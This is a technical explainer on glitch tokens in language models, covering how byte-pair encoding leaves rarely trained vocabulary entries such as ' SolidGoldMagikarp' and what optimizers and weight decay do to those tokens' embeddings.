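# Glitch Tokens and Spelling: How Language Models Handle Vocabulary Entries They Rarely Saw in Training

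## Tokens, embeddings and the problem of spelling

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of bytes, and it handles each token as a single numbered item. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all its tokens. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", with the space in front. Early in 2023, Cooper and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it answered with the word "distribute". When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat another entry, " TheNitromeFan", it spelled out the letters l, o, r, o, w, i, n.

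Anyone could copy the string from a page, but a language model fails to, partly because it receives tokens instead of letters.

### From text to numbers

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The string " mayonnaise" becomes three numbers, 743, 6415 and 786 (Watkins, 2023, *The “spelling miracle”*). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token, so many common words have their own number while longer or rarer ones take several.

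The usual way to build such a list is byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old data-compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words so that translation systems could handle words outside a fixed dictionary. The procedure starts by splitting every word into single characters and adding a mark (here a dot) for the end of the word. It counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, and then counts again. The person building the vocabulary decides in advance how many merges to make, and each merge adds one entry.

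Sample code in the paper runs this on a tiny text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The first five merges come out like this:

| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | l o w · / l o w e r · / n e w e s t · / w i d e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w · / l o w e r · / n e w es t · / w i d es t · |
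| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w · / l o w e r · / n e w est · / w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | l o w · / l o w e r · / n e w est· / w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w · / lo w e r · / n e w est· / w i d est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low · / low e r · / n e w est· / w i d est· |

The code first merges "e" and "s", which occur together nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs also occur nine times, and the code takes whichever it counted first. After five merges, the word "lowest", which is not in the sample text, splits into "low" and "est·". The entry "es" stays in the vocabulary, although every "es" in the text is now part of a longer unit.

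The tokenizer keeps the merges as an ordered list of rules and applies them in that order to every new text, so the order affects the result. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, use the example of the made-up word " abcd", which begins with a space. In each ordering they consider, the first rule joins the space to "a". If the rule joining "b" and "c" comes before the rule joining "c" and "d", the word becomes " a" and "bcd". If those two rules are swapped, it becomes " ab" and "cd".

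In most current vocabularies the space before a word is part of the token, so the same word gets different numbers with and without a space in front. Capitals and punctuation have the same effect. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the capitalised form into quite different pieces. The variants of "strawberry" listed in the paper use 22 distinct tokens in total, and "apple" has eleven vocabulary entries for its various forms.

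### From numbers to vectors and back

The model uses a token's number only to look up a row in a large table, the input embedding matrix, which has one row per token. Each row is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2, called the token's input embedding. This list is all the rest of the network receives about the token's identity. The rows start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with everything else in the model.

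The network's layers then combine the embeddings of all the tokens so far into a final state, which is another list of numbers, usually of the same length. To choose what comes next, the model compares this state with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, again one per token. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, set out the calculation. The score of a token is the dot product of its output embedding with the final state: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

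p(k) = exp(v_k · h) / Σ_j exp(v_j · h)

Here h is the final state, v_k is the output embedding of token k, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

In a toy model with three tokens and vectors of length two, the final state might be (2, 1) and the output embeddings (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The scores are then 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A real model does the same calculation over fifty thousand tokens or more for each token it writes.

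The model reads ordinary text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

To repeat a token, the network therefore has to start from the token's input embedding and produce a final state whose dot product with the same token's output embedding is the highest score in the vocabulary. When ChatGPT wrote "distribute", another token had scored higher than the one it was asked to repeat.

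Some models use one matrix for both jobs, an arrangement called weight tying that Press and Wolf recommended. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and Google's Gemma tie their embeddings, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 keep two separate matrices. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the versions with up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, and those with 8 billion or more do not. Tying saves a lot of space in a small model. In the smallest member of Pythia, a family of open research models, the embedding matrices make up more than 73 per cent of all parameters, compared with about 9 per cent in the version with 2.8 billion parameters.

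When a model uses one matrix for both its input and output embeddings, the matrix has to compromise between the two roles, and it ends up closer to an output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with a shared matrix (tied) and one with separate matrices (untied). After fitting the best linear map between each pair of matrices, they measured how closely the vectors for the same token pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The tied matrix scored 0.72 against the untied model's output embeddings and 0.53 against its input embeddings. The two versions were trained on different editions of the dataset, so tying was not the only difference between them, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering.

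A language model looks up a token's input embedding only when that token occurs in the text, but it scores every token's output embedding at every step. A rare token's input embedding is therefore used much less often than its output embedding.

### Why the model has to infer the letters

In GPT-3's vocabulary, " cheese" is number 9891. To spell it in capitals with hyphens, the model has to write eleven tokens: 34, 12, 39, 12, 36, 12, 36, 12, 50, 12, 36. Number 34 is C, 12 is the hyphen, 39 is H, and so on. The number 9891 doesn't indicate which letters the word contains. The embedding in row 9891 starts as random numbers, so it doesn't contain the spelling at first either. Sato and Sasano note that training never supplies character-level information explicitly.

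Watkins asks the reader to imagine a person shut in a room with unlimited time and a vast library of English in which token numbers replace all the words. The person knows English, and knows that 26 of the numbers stand for the capital letters and one for the hyphen, but not which ones. Someone then gives the person the number 9891 and asks for the list of numbers that spells it. A language model starts with even less than this person, because it has no prior knowledge of an alphabet or of the idea of a word.

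Training text contains clues about how tokens are spelled. Writers occasionally spell a word out letter by letter, glossaries list words in alphabetical order, and a typing error can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Models learn to spell most ordinary tokens from clues like these, and *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) examines where in the network that knowledge is located.

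Models that don't see the letters in their tokens struggle with spelling even for common words. In OpenAI's 2020 tests, no version of GPT-3 could reverse the letters of a word, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* notes that such tasks require a model to work out the structure within its tokens. Rabe and colleagues tried adding the spelling to the input. They trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order, one with ordinary input embeddings and the other with embeddings that also included vectors for the first 16 bytes of each token. With the spelling added, their largest model's accuracy at counting a given letter in a word rose from 12.6 to 27.4 per cent, and its accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3 to 16.2 per cent. Only the input differed, so the gains came from the added spelling. Neither version ever reversed a word correctly. These are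 small models, with under a billion parameters, and 27 per cent is still a poor score, so part of the difficulty lies in using the letters once the model has them.

An ordinary model must also learn the spelling of "apple" separately for " apple", "Apple" and each of the other entries, because nothing in the vocabulary marks them as the same word. It has plenty of text to learn from for all of them. But a model learns a token's spelling from the places where the token appears, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" rarely appeared in training.

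### The 2023 discovery and the terms that followed

Jessica Cooper, who then published as Jessica Rumbelow, and Matthew Watkins found faulty tokens by accident. They had sorted GPT token embeddings into clusters of similar vectors and were checking which token lay nearest the centre of each. The same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they seemed unrelated to the clusters. Web searches turned up little about the strings, so the pair asked ChatGPT, and its bewildering answers led them to investigate. They published their findings on 5 February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI.

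Cooper and Watkins also reported that many of these tokens made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where a model always takes its highest-scoring token and so in theory should always give the same answer. A few months later, Willison (2023) noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 had trouble too, treating " davidjl", a single token in its vocabulary, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

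The phrase "glitch tokens", which Willison credits to Riley Goodside, has been used to describe both a behaviour and its cause, and it helps to keep the two separate. LessWrong's reference page *Glitch Tokens* defines them as tokens that cause anomalous output. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of how to detect such tokens automatically, applies the phrase to tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the training text. It traces them to the disconnect between building a tokenizer and training a model.

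A glitch token is a token that makes a model misbehave, for instance by failing to repeat it. An under-trained token occurred very rarely in the model's training text, and an untrained token is known never to have occurred there. Such certainty is unusual, but some cases are clear. The makers of GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, added 143 dummy entries to round the list up to 50,400, and no text contains them.

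Most glitch tokens are under-trained, so people use the terms interchangeably. But a model can repeat a rare token without trouble, and it can fail on a common one for an unrelated reason. Anyone with access to a model can test whether a token glitches, but counting how often it occurred requires the training text, which developers often don't release.

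## How a token enters the vocabulary and then hardly appears in training

BPE gives a string its own entry because the string was frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer. The model may then train on different text, or on a cleaned version of the same text, in which the string is rare. Even when the text is identical, merging leaves entries that the finished tokenizer almost never uses.

### Tokenizers built on one text and used on another

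GPT-2's vocabulary contains many junk strings from the web. In 2023 LessWrong users traced most of the strings that Cooper and Watkins had found. Several, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members take turns posting the next whole number. Another member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison, which would explain the token " davidjl". "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" come from the code behind an online shop's product pages, and other entries come from the log files of video games.

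Whether such an entry is under-trained depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on different text. *Fishing for Magikarp* reports a test of the most suspicious 2 per cent of entries in each model, which counted an entry as confirmed as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1 per cent probability on every prompt asking for it. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. GPT-J and Phi-2 also had more confirmed tokens overall, probably because their training text differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer.

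The contrast is clearer in a second group of models. GPT-NeoX, an open model, uses a new tokenizer built on The Pile, a public dataset, and was trained on the same dataset. OLMo uses that tokenizer too but was trained on other text.

| Vocabulary | Model | Entries tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
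| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |

The models differ in more than their data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the mismatch. Still, a jump from 10 to 178 with the same vocabulary is hard to explain without that mismatch. *Fishing for Magikarp* identifies the similarity between the tokenizer's training text and the model's training text as the most important factor apart from vocabulary size.

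In newer models, vocabulary size is a poor guide to the share of glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026), which uses a much broader criterion for a glitch, counts 19.5 per cent of Mistral-7B's vocabulary as glitch tokens. That is the highest share of any model it lists, although Mistral-7B has the smallest vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 have the same vocabulary, but the paper gives 17.2 per cent for the smaller and 12.4 per cent for the larger. Because the criterion is so broad, some of the failures probably come from the smaller model being weaker.

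### The dispute over GPT-2's training text

People disagree about whether OpenAI built GPT-2's tokenizer and trained the model on different text. One of the odd tokens, " gmaxwell", is the username of a Bitcoin developer. He suggested on LessWrong that the tokenizer's text had contained a lot of automated harassment aimed at him. Someone might then have removed that material before training, perhaps only because it was repetitive, leaving the model no examples of the token to learn from.

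Another commenter noted that OpenAI's GPT-2 paper mentions no separate dataset for the tokenizer and describes the tokenizer after the web scrape. Normally, a tokenizer would also be fitted to the text the model will read. This commenter found it more plausible that Reddit had deleted the material in bulk between the two steps, but saw little evidence for that either.

Lao Mein's LessWrong post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* counts the tokens in OpenWebText, an outside reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. GPT-2's merged tokens are numbered in the order BPE created them, so two tokens with similar numbers were about equally common in the tokenizer's text when they were created. " behavioural", number 41,672, occurs 7,724 times in OpenWebText, while " TheNitromeFan", number 42,090, doesn't occur at all. The tokenizer's text must have contained thousands of mentions of TheNitromeFan that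 OpenWebText lacks.

The reconstruction may be missing pages that GPT-2 was trained on, so this doesn't show that OpenAI used two datasets. When Lao Mein prompted GPT-2 with " TheNitromeFan" and a blank line, it continued with a sentence about "the history of this subreddit", which suggests that GPT-2 was trained on Reddit pages containing the name. This is weak evidence, because blank lines are themselves common in Reddit text. It remains unclear whether GPT-2 and its tokenizer were trained on different datasets. GPT-J and Phi-2 were trained on different data from their tokenizers, because their developers reused an existing tokenizer.

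### Merge fragments

Some entries would be rare in training even if the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text. The shorter pieces of a long token stay in the vocabulary, as "es" does in the "lowest" example. Once " TheNitromeFan" is a token, the tokenizer uses it for every " TheNitromeFan" in the text, so " TheNitrome" appears only where something else follows it.

Ordinary words also leave fragments in the vocabulary. Watkins and Cooper had listed " practition" among the tokens whose origin would probably stay a mystery. Lao Mein found that GPT-2's vocabulary also contains " practitioner" and " practitioners", which occur 9,942 and 14,646 times in OpenWebText. " practition" occurs 13 times, mostly in misspellings, in the rare word "practitioning" and in words broken across lines. One of the misspellings is "practitionerr", which the tokenizer splits into " practition" and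 "err" instead of " practitioner" and "r". This puzzled Lao Mein, but it follows from the order of the merge rules. The tokenizer applies the rule that creates "err" (number 8,056) before the rule that creates " practitioner" (32,110), so "er" is already part of "err" and can't be joined to " practition".

Lao Mein also proposed a way to spot such fragments from the vocabulary alone, since a fragment whose number is close to its parent's probably never occurs by itself. Suppose that " TheNitrome" occurs 5,000 times in the tokenizer's text and that "Fan" follows every time. BPE creates " TheNitrome" when no other pair has a higher count. The new pair " TheNitrome" + "Fan" also has a count of 5,000, so BPE merges it into the parent, " TheNitromeFan", almost immediately. If "Fan" followed only 3,000 times, BPE would first merge every pair with a higher count, and the parent would get a much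 later number.

The token numbers in several families fit this well. " TheNitrome" is 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are 40,240, 40,241 and 40,242. The shorter piece "oreAnd" is slightly further away at 40,219 and also appears in function names such as "IgnoreAndReturn". The same thing happens in Chinese. In Alibaba's Qwen tokenizer, a four-character idiom meaning "confusing" is number 115,135, and its first three characters, which nobody uses alone, are number 115,134.

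*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the order of a tokenizer's merges to estimate the mixture of languages and programming code in the data the tokenizer was built on.

But we can infer little from a wide gap between token numbers. "GoldMagikarp" is number 42,202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 43,453, yet neither occurs in OpenWebText. Lao Mein suggests that Reddit pages often print a username twice, once after "u/" and once alone. The tokenizer splits the first form into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", with no space before "Solid", so only some of the occurrences count towards the pair that creates " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is enough to delay the merge. Lao Mein adds that the full name may have become a token only after BPE had read more of the user's posts, but this can't be right, because BPE counts pairs across the whole text before every merge.

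" practition" is an exception for a different reason. It almost never occurs alone, yet its number, 17,629, is more than 6,000 below that of its first parent, " practitioners" (24,068). Two common words share the fragment, and " practitioners" accounts for only about 60 per cent of their combined occurrences. Close numbers are therefore good evidence that a fragment is rare, but looking only for close numbers would miss fragments with several common parents.

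### How many fragments there are, and what happens without them

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measured fragments directly, by running six tokenizers over a large English web dataset. They call them intermediate merge residues and identify them with two numbers. The first is the share of a token's occurrences that survive later merges:

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

F₁ is how often the token appears in the finished tokenization, and F₂ is how often the longer tokens built from it appear. With Lao Mein's counts for GPT-2, " practition" would score 13 / (13 + 9,942 + 14,646), or about 0.0005.

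A low R doesn't by itself make a token useless. "import" and "re" also occur mostly inside longer tokens, but "import" is a word and "re" is a prefix with many uses. The second number therefore measures how varied a token's neighbours are. For the token on the right, it is the entropy

S_right(t) = −Σ p(s | t) log p(s | t)

where p(s | t) is the probability that token s comes next after t. Sun and colleagues calculate the same thing for the left side and keep the smaller value. The fragment " includ" has few possible continuations, such as "e", "ing" and "ed", so its entropy is low. A token counts as a residue only if both R and the entropy are low.

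By this definition, residues make up between 4.1 per cent (BLOOM) and 10.4 per cent (Gemma 3) of the Latin-alphabet tokens in the six vocabularies. GPT-4o's tokenizer has 10,337 residues, or 8 per cent. These shares are approximate, and the ranking is not very informative, because the paper uses different cut-offs for R for different types of tokenizer and, for some tokenizers, gives the cut-off as 0.15 in one place and 0.25 in another.

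Most residues are probably not glitch tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* typically confirms 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary as glitch tokens. Lao Mein found that "ortunately", which occurred 14 times, behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2, while " volunte", which occurred 34 times, didn't. A few dozen misspellings may be enough for a model to handle a fragment passably.

LiteToken removes residues from a finished tokenizer without retraining the model. It runs the original tokenizer, undoes the merges behind any residue, and merges the pieces again using only the remaining entries. For example, the original Qwen tokenizer splits " corruptions" into " cor" and "ruptions". Splitting the residue "ruptions" gives "ru", "ption" and "s", and merging again gives " corruption" and "s". LiteToken also deletes the residues' output embeddings, so the model can no longer generate them.

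Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sentences that each contained at least one residue. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed by half a point or less. In Qwen3-8B the two values were 9.4 and 9.9, and the model's score on a standard question-answering test went from 0.833 to 0.829. LiteToken helped on misspelled questions. Misspellings that produced residues lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.78 points out of 100 with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 points with LiteToken. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the drops were 0.98 and 0.29 points. These gains are small and come from questions altered specifically to trigger residues, but they suggest that a model can do without thousands of these entries.

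### Tokens that come from one document

BPE counts a string's total occurrences across all files, so a string repeated thousands of times in one file can enter the vocabulary as easily as a string that appears once in each of thousands of files. Outsiders usually can't prove that a token came from a single file, but the developers of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, published their tokenizer's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* traces several of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens to single documents. One document illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating a run-together version of the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum". Another contained strings in base-64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, which produced the token "BjKPZFq". A third held solutions to the word game Wordle sorted by dialect, which produced the token "Ostschwizertütsch", the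 name of an eastern Swiss variety of German.

The "Lorem ipsum" document wasted more than one vocabulary entry. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) traced the merges behind StarCoder2's token 48,263, a long variable name made from the placeholder text. The name misspells "ipsum" as "ipum", so the token could not match even a file that spelled the placeholder correctly. BPE built the token in steps, and the vocabulary keeps every intermediate token, many of them also under-trained. Names of variables and functions, or parts of them, made up 44 per cent of the StarCoder2 tokens that looked most under-trained.

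Chizhov and colleagues then changed the rule for choosing merges. Instead of ranking pairs by frequency F alone, their most successful version picks the pair with the highest value of

F · log R · L

where R is now the number of code repositories that contain the pair and L is the number of programming languages. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a pair from a single repository scores zero however often it occurs there.

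They trained 100-million-parameter models on the same code, changing only the tokenizer, and tested the 646 most suspicious tokens in each. With ordinary BPE, 640 of them failed, compared with 44 under the new rule, which also compressed unseen code slightly better. This comparison is the most direct evidence that narrow sources cause under-training. However, they trained the tokenizers on only 36,052 files, so any one repository had more influence than it would in a large commercial dataset. The tokens that still failed were mostly fragments such as "OOLEAN" and "trieve", from "BOOLEAN" and "retrieve", which the new rule can't prevent because the full words are common everywhere.

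### Preprocessing and configuration errors

Sometimes the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model have the same source, but a program cleaned one differently. Windows files traditionally end each line with two invisible characters, a carriage return and a line feed, and many cleaning programs delete the carriage return. Mistral's vocabulary has many entries made of punctuation followed by a carriage return, and *Fishing for Magikarp* identifies them as the main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral's models. In GPT-2, nearly all the invisible control characters, including the tab, appear untrained. The vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese and English model, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". In code, a backslash followed by "n" means a new line, so a program that dropped the backslash may have left the "n" attached to the next word.

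Other entries are impossible to reach from ordinary text. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses the byte values from 245 to 255, yet the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral vocabularies give every byte a token. Developers also add entries by hand, and these can conflict with the tokenizer's rules. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces and whose embeddings show no sign of training. In OLMo, hand-added tokens for runs of spaces keep the tokenizer from producing more than 200 entries that combine spaces and line breaks. Many of those entries still appear to have been trained, and *Fishing for Magikarp* traces the problem in part to a change in the tokenizer software.

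Users can't trigger an unreachable token by typing normal text, so such entries mostly waste space. The carriage-return tokens are a more practical problem, because anyone who pastes text from a Windows file may send them to the model.

### Inherited and enlarged vocabularies

Building a tokenizer on a large multilingual dataset takes effort, so developers often start from an existing one. The vocabulary that OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries, and Alibaba extended it to more than 150,000 for Qwen. Qwen inherited leftovers such as "$PostalCodesNL" and gained new ones, including archaic Chinese characters and valid Korean characters that never occur in normal text. *Fishing for Magikarp* tested 2,966 suspicious entries in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, and 2,450 failed. Meta added 28,000 entries to the same base for Llama 3, and 556 of 2,540 suspicious entries failed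 in the 8-billion-parameter version. StableLM2, which uses the base with only slight changes, had 138 failures among 1,997. The number of under-trained tokens therefore depends on the additions and the new model's training text as well as the inherited vocabulary.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this vocabulary with one of about 200,000 entries, and Chinese speakers soon noticed that many of the longer Chinese entries were advertisements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had six experts label every Chinese token of more than two characters. They classed 773 of them, or 46.6 per cent, as polluted, including 459 connected with online gambling and 219 with pornography. One of the polluted tokens means "win the lottery every day". The older GPT-4 vocabulary had no such tokens, and an automatic detector found 48 in Qwen's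 and 6 in Llama 3's.

In *Problematic Tokens*, Wang, Lin and Zhao (2024) offer an explanation for the spam. Large companies in mainland China hold most of the valuable Chinese text and block outside programs from collecting it, while the open Chinese web beyond the mainland has hundreds of thousands of gambling and adult sites. Spam would therefore be frequent in the text used to build a tokenizer from the open web. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the data that could confirm it.

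The models handle these tokens badly. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat them, it succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, repeated every phrase.

It is less clear that the tokens were rare in training. OpenAI may have removed the spam after building the tokenizer, as the Bitcoin developer suggested for GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the phrases were common in the web text used in the first stage of training, but missing from the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. As an example, they cite a news page in a public dataset where one gambling phrase occurs 67 times, but a single page from a dataset OpenAI didn't make is weak evidence.

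*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a LessWrong post, argues from the embeddings of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, that OpenAI trained on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that the size of an embedding depends on several factors besides how often the token occurred. Unpleasant vocabulary entries also aren't always under-trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds groups of objectionable words in Qwen2.5 that strongly affected the output embeddings, and takes this as a sign that they appeared too often in training.

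Later models reused GPT-4o's vocabulary, including its polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues list o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 among the models with these tokens, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card says that model uses GPT-4o's tokenizer with extra tokens for formatting chats. OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the training text for gpt-oss, but the vocabulary had already been built for an earlier model.

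## What training does to the vectors of a rarely seen token

A model trains in small steps, each on a batch of text. At each step, the training program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the batch. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. It moves every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far.

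A parameter that did not affect the predictions has a gradient of zero. This is usually true of a rare token's input embedding but not of its output embedding, so training affects the two vectors very differently.

### The input embedding

In a model with separate input and output matrices, the input embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" gets a gradient only from batches that contain " SolidGoldMagikarp". The rest of the time, only weight decay can change it. Weight decay is a rule that shrinks weights slightly at each step, and in its usual form a step looks like this:

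w_new = (1 − ηλ) · w_old − (gradient step)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If the token never appears, the gradient step is zero, and after T steps the random starting vector w_0 has become

w_T = (1 − ηλ)^T · w_0 ≈ e^(−ηλT) · w_0

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99997. After 500,000 steps, the vector keeps about e^−15, or three ten-millionths, of its starting length, since 0.0003 × 0.1 × 500,000 = 15. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the effect. If the rate averaged half as much, about 1/1,800 of the starting length would remain.

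Decay also shrinks the vectors of tokens that appear occasionally. At these settings, it halves a vector about every 23,000 steps, so the vector of a token that appears once every 100,000 steps loses 95 per cent of what it gained from one appearance before the next.

According to *Fishing for Magikarp*, the first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so the input embedding of an unseen token kept its random starting value. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affects only the weights used in each training step, so an unseen token's embedding also stays where it started. OLMo v1.7 does apply decay to its embeddings, and its untrained tokens have input embeddings with lengths close to zero.

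In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, an unusually short input embedding is still a good sign of an under-trained token, but in the first OLMo it isn't, probably because the models' vectors started at different lengths. Lopardo and colleagues measured the input embeddings of a later OLMo model with separate matrices after 10,000 training steps. The lengths clustered between about 0.8 and 1.0 for common and rare tokens alike, because the vectors had barely moved from their starting values.

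### The output embedding

The gradient for an output embedding follows from the softmax formula. Let h be the final state, v_k the output embedding of token k, and c the correct next token. The loss is

L = −log p(c) = −v_c · h + log Σ_k exp(v_k · h)

To get the gradient for token j, differentiate with respect to v_j. The first term contributes −h if j is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The second contributes exp(v_j · h) / Σ_k exp(v_k · h), which is p(j), times h. So

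∂L/∂v_j = (p(j) − 1) · h  if j is the correct token
∂L/∂v_j = p(j) · h  if it is not

In the toy model with three tokens, h was (2, 1) and the probabilities were about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first token is correct, the gradients for the three vectors are −0.16h, 0.11h and 0.04h. A gradient descent step moves the first vector towards h and the other two away from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the third vector moves from (−1, 2) to about (−1.008, 1.996), and its score for this state falls from 0 to −0.02.

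A token that is never the correct next token only ever gets pushed away from the final state h, in proportion to the probability p(j) the model gives it. Ignoring weight decay, its output embedding ends up at its starting value minus the learning rate times the sum of p(j) · h over everything the model has read. The final states in a language model have a nonzero average, so the pushes add up in the direction opposite to that average, while the parts of h that vary from one context to the next largely cancel. Every unused token gets nearly the same pushes, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu described this common push in 2021.

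The pushes also reduce the differences between unused tokens. Of any two unused tokens, the one with the higher score in a given context also has the higher probability, so training pushes its score down harder. With plain gradient descent and small steps, the distance between their vectors can only shrink.

The network itself can adapt too. The gradient for the final state h is Σ_k p(k) · v_k − v_c, so training moves h towards the correct token's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the vectors. Once hundreds of unused entries share a direction, the network can lower all their scores at once by adding a constant component to h that points the opposite way. *Fishing for Magikarp* proposes this as one way to interpret the shared direction, but calls its account of the output side a working hypothesis. The evidence is indirect. The paper doesn't look for the constant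 component inside a network, but it does show that the shared direction can be used to find rare tokens.

### What the Adam optimizer changes

So far the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, has been plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. With gradient descent, the push on an unused token shrinks in proportion to its probability p(j). Most developers instead use Adam, which divides each parameter's change by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. A parameter with tiny but consistent gradients therefore still moves by about the full learning rate at each step.

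*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studies the effect in a simplified model with one adjustable score per token and no context. One optimizer it covers is sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. An unused token's gradient is always positive, so its score falls by the learning rate at every step. At a rate of 0.0003, it falls by 150 over 500,000 steps. Over the same number of steps, plain gradient descent at that rate would lower the score by only about 0.003 if the token's probability started at one in 50,000.

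This exaggerates the practical difference, since people who use plain gradient descent choose much higher learning rates. Sign descent also lowers the logits of many other rare tokens, and lowering every token's logit equally doesn't change the probabilities. In a real model the sign of the gradient also depends on h, so some of the steps cancel. But sign descent keeps lowering an unused token's logit in full-sized steps however unlikely the token already is, and Adam does much the same.

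Adam also holds down tokens that do appear, if they are rare enough. When a rare token appears, its gradient is large, and so is the running estimate that Adam divides by, which limits the upward step. The estimate then shrinks during the long gap before the next appearance, so the small downward steps get bigger. Kar works out where the token's probability settles for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, if the token appears at regular intervals. As a fraction of the token's true frequency q, the probability is approximately

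κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ is the share of the old estimate that the optimizer keeps at each step. The fraction is 0.77 when κ is 1, 0.22 when κ is 5 and 0.03 when κ is 10. When Kar simulated tokens that appeared at random intervals, the shortfall was larger, and near κ = 5 the probability settled at about 3 per cent of the true frequency.

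These experiments are small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and the formula doesn't cover full output vectors. Large models also use much bigger batches. The OLMo run that Lopardo and colleagues studied read about 2 million tokens per step. At that batch size, with β₂ at 0.95, κ would exceed 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 40 million. Most ordinary words are far more common than that, but under-trained tokens may not be.

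Adam's scaling helps the input embeddings of rare tokens. After a token has been absent for a long time, Adam's running average of squared gradients for its row is close to zero, so the next appearance produces a large step. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a single appearance moves each number in the row by about 30 times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of how small the gradient was. This may be one reason a model can handle a token passably after a few dozen occurrences.

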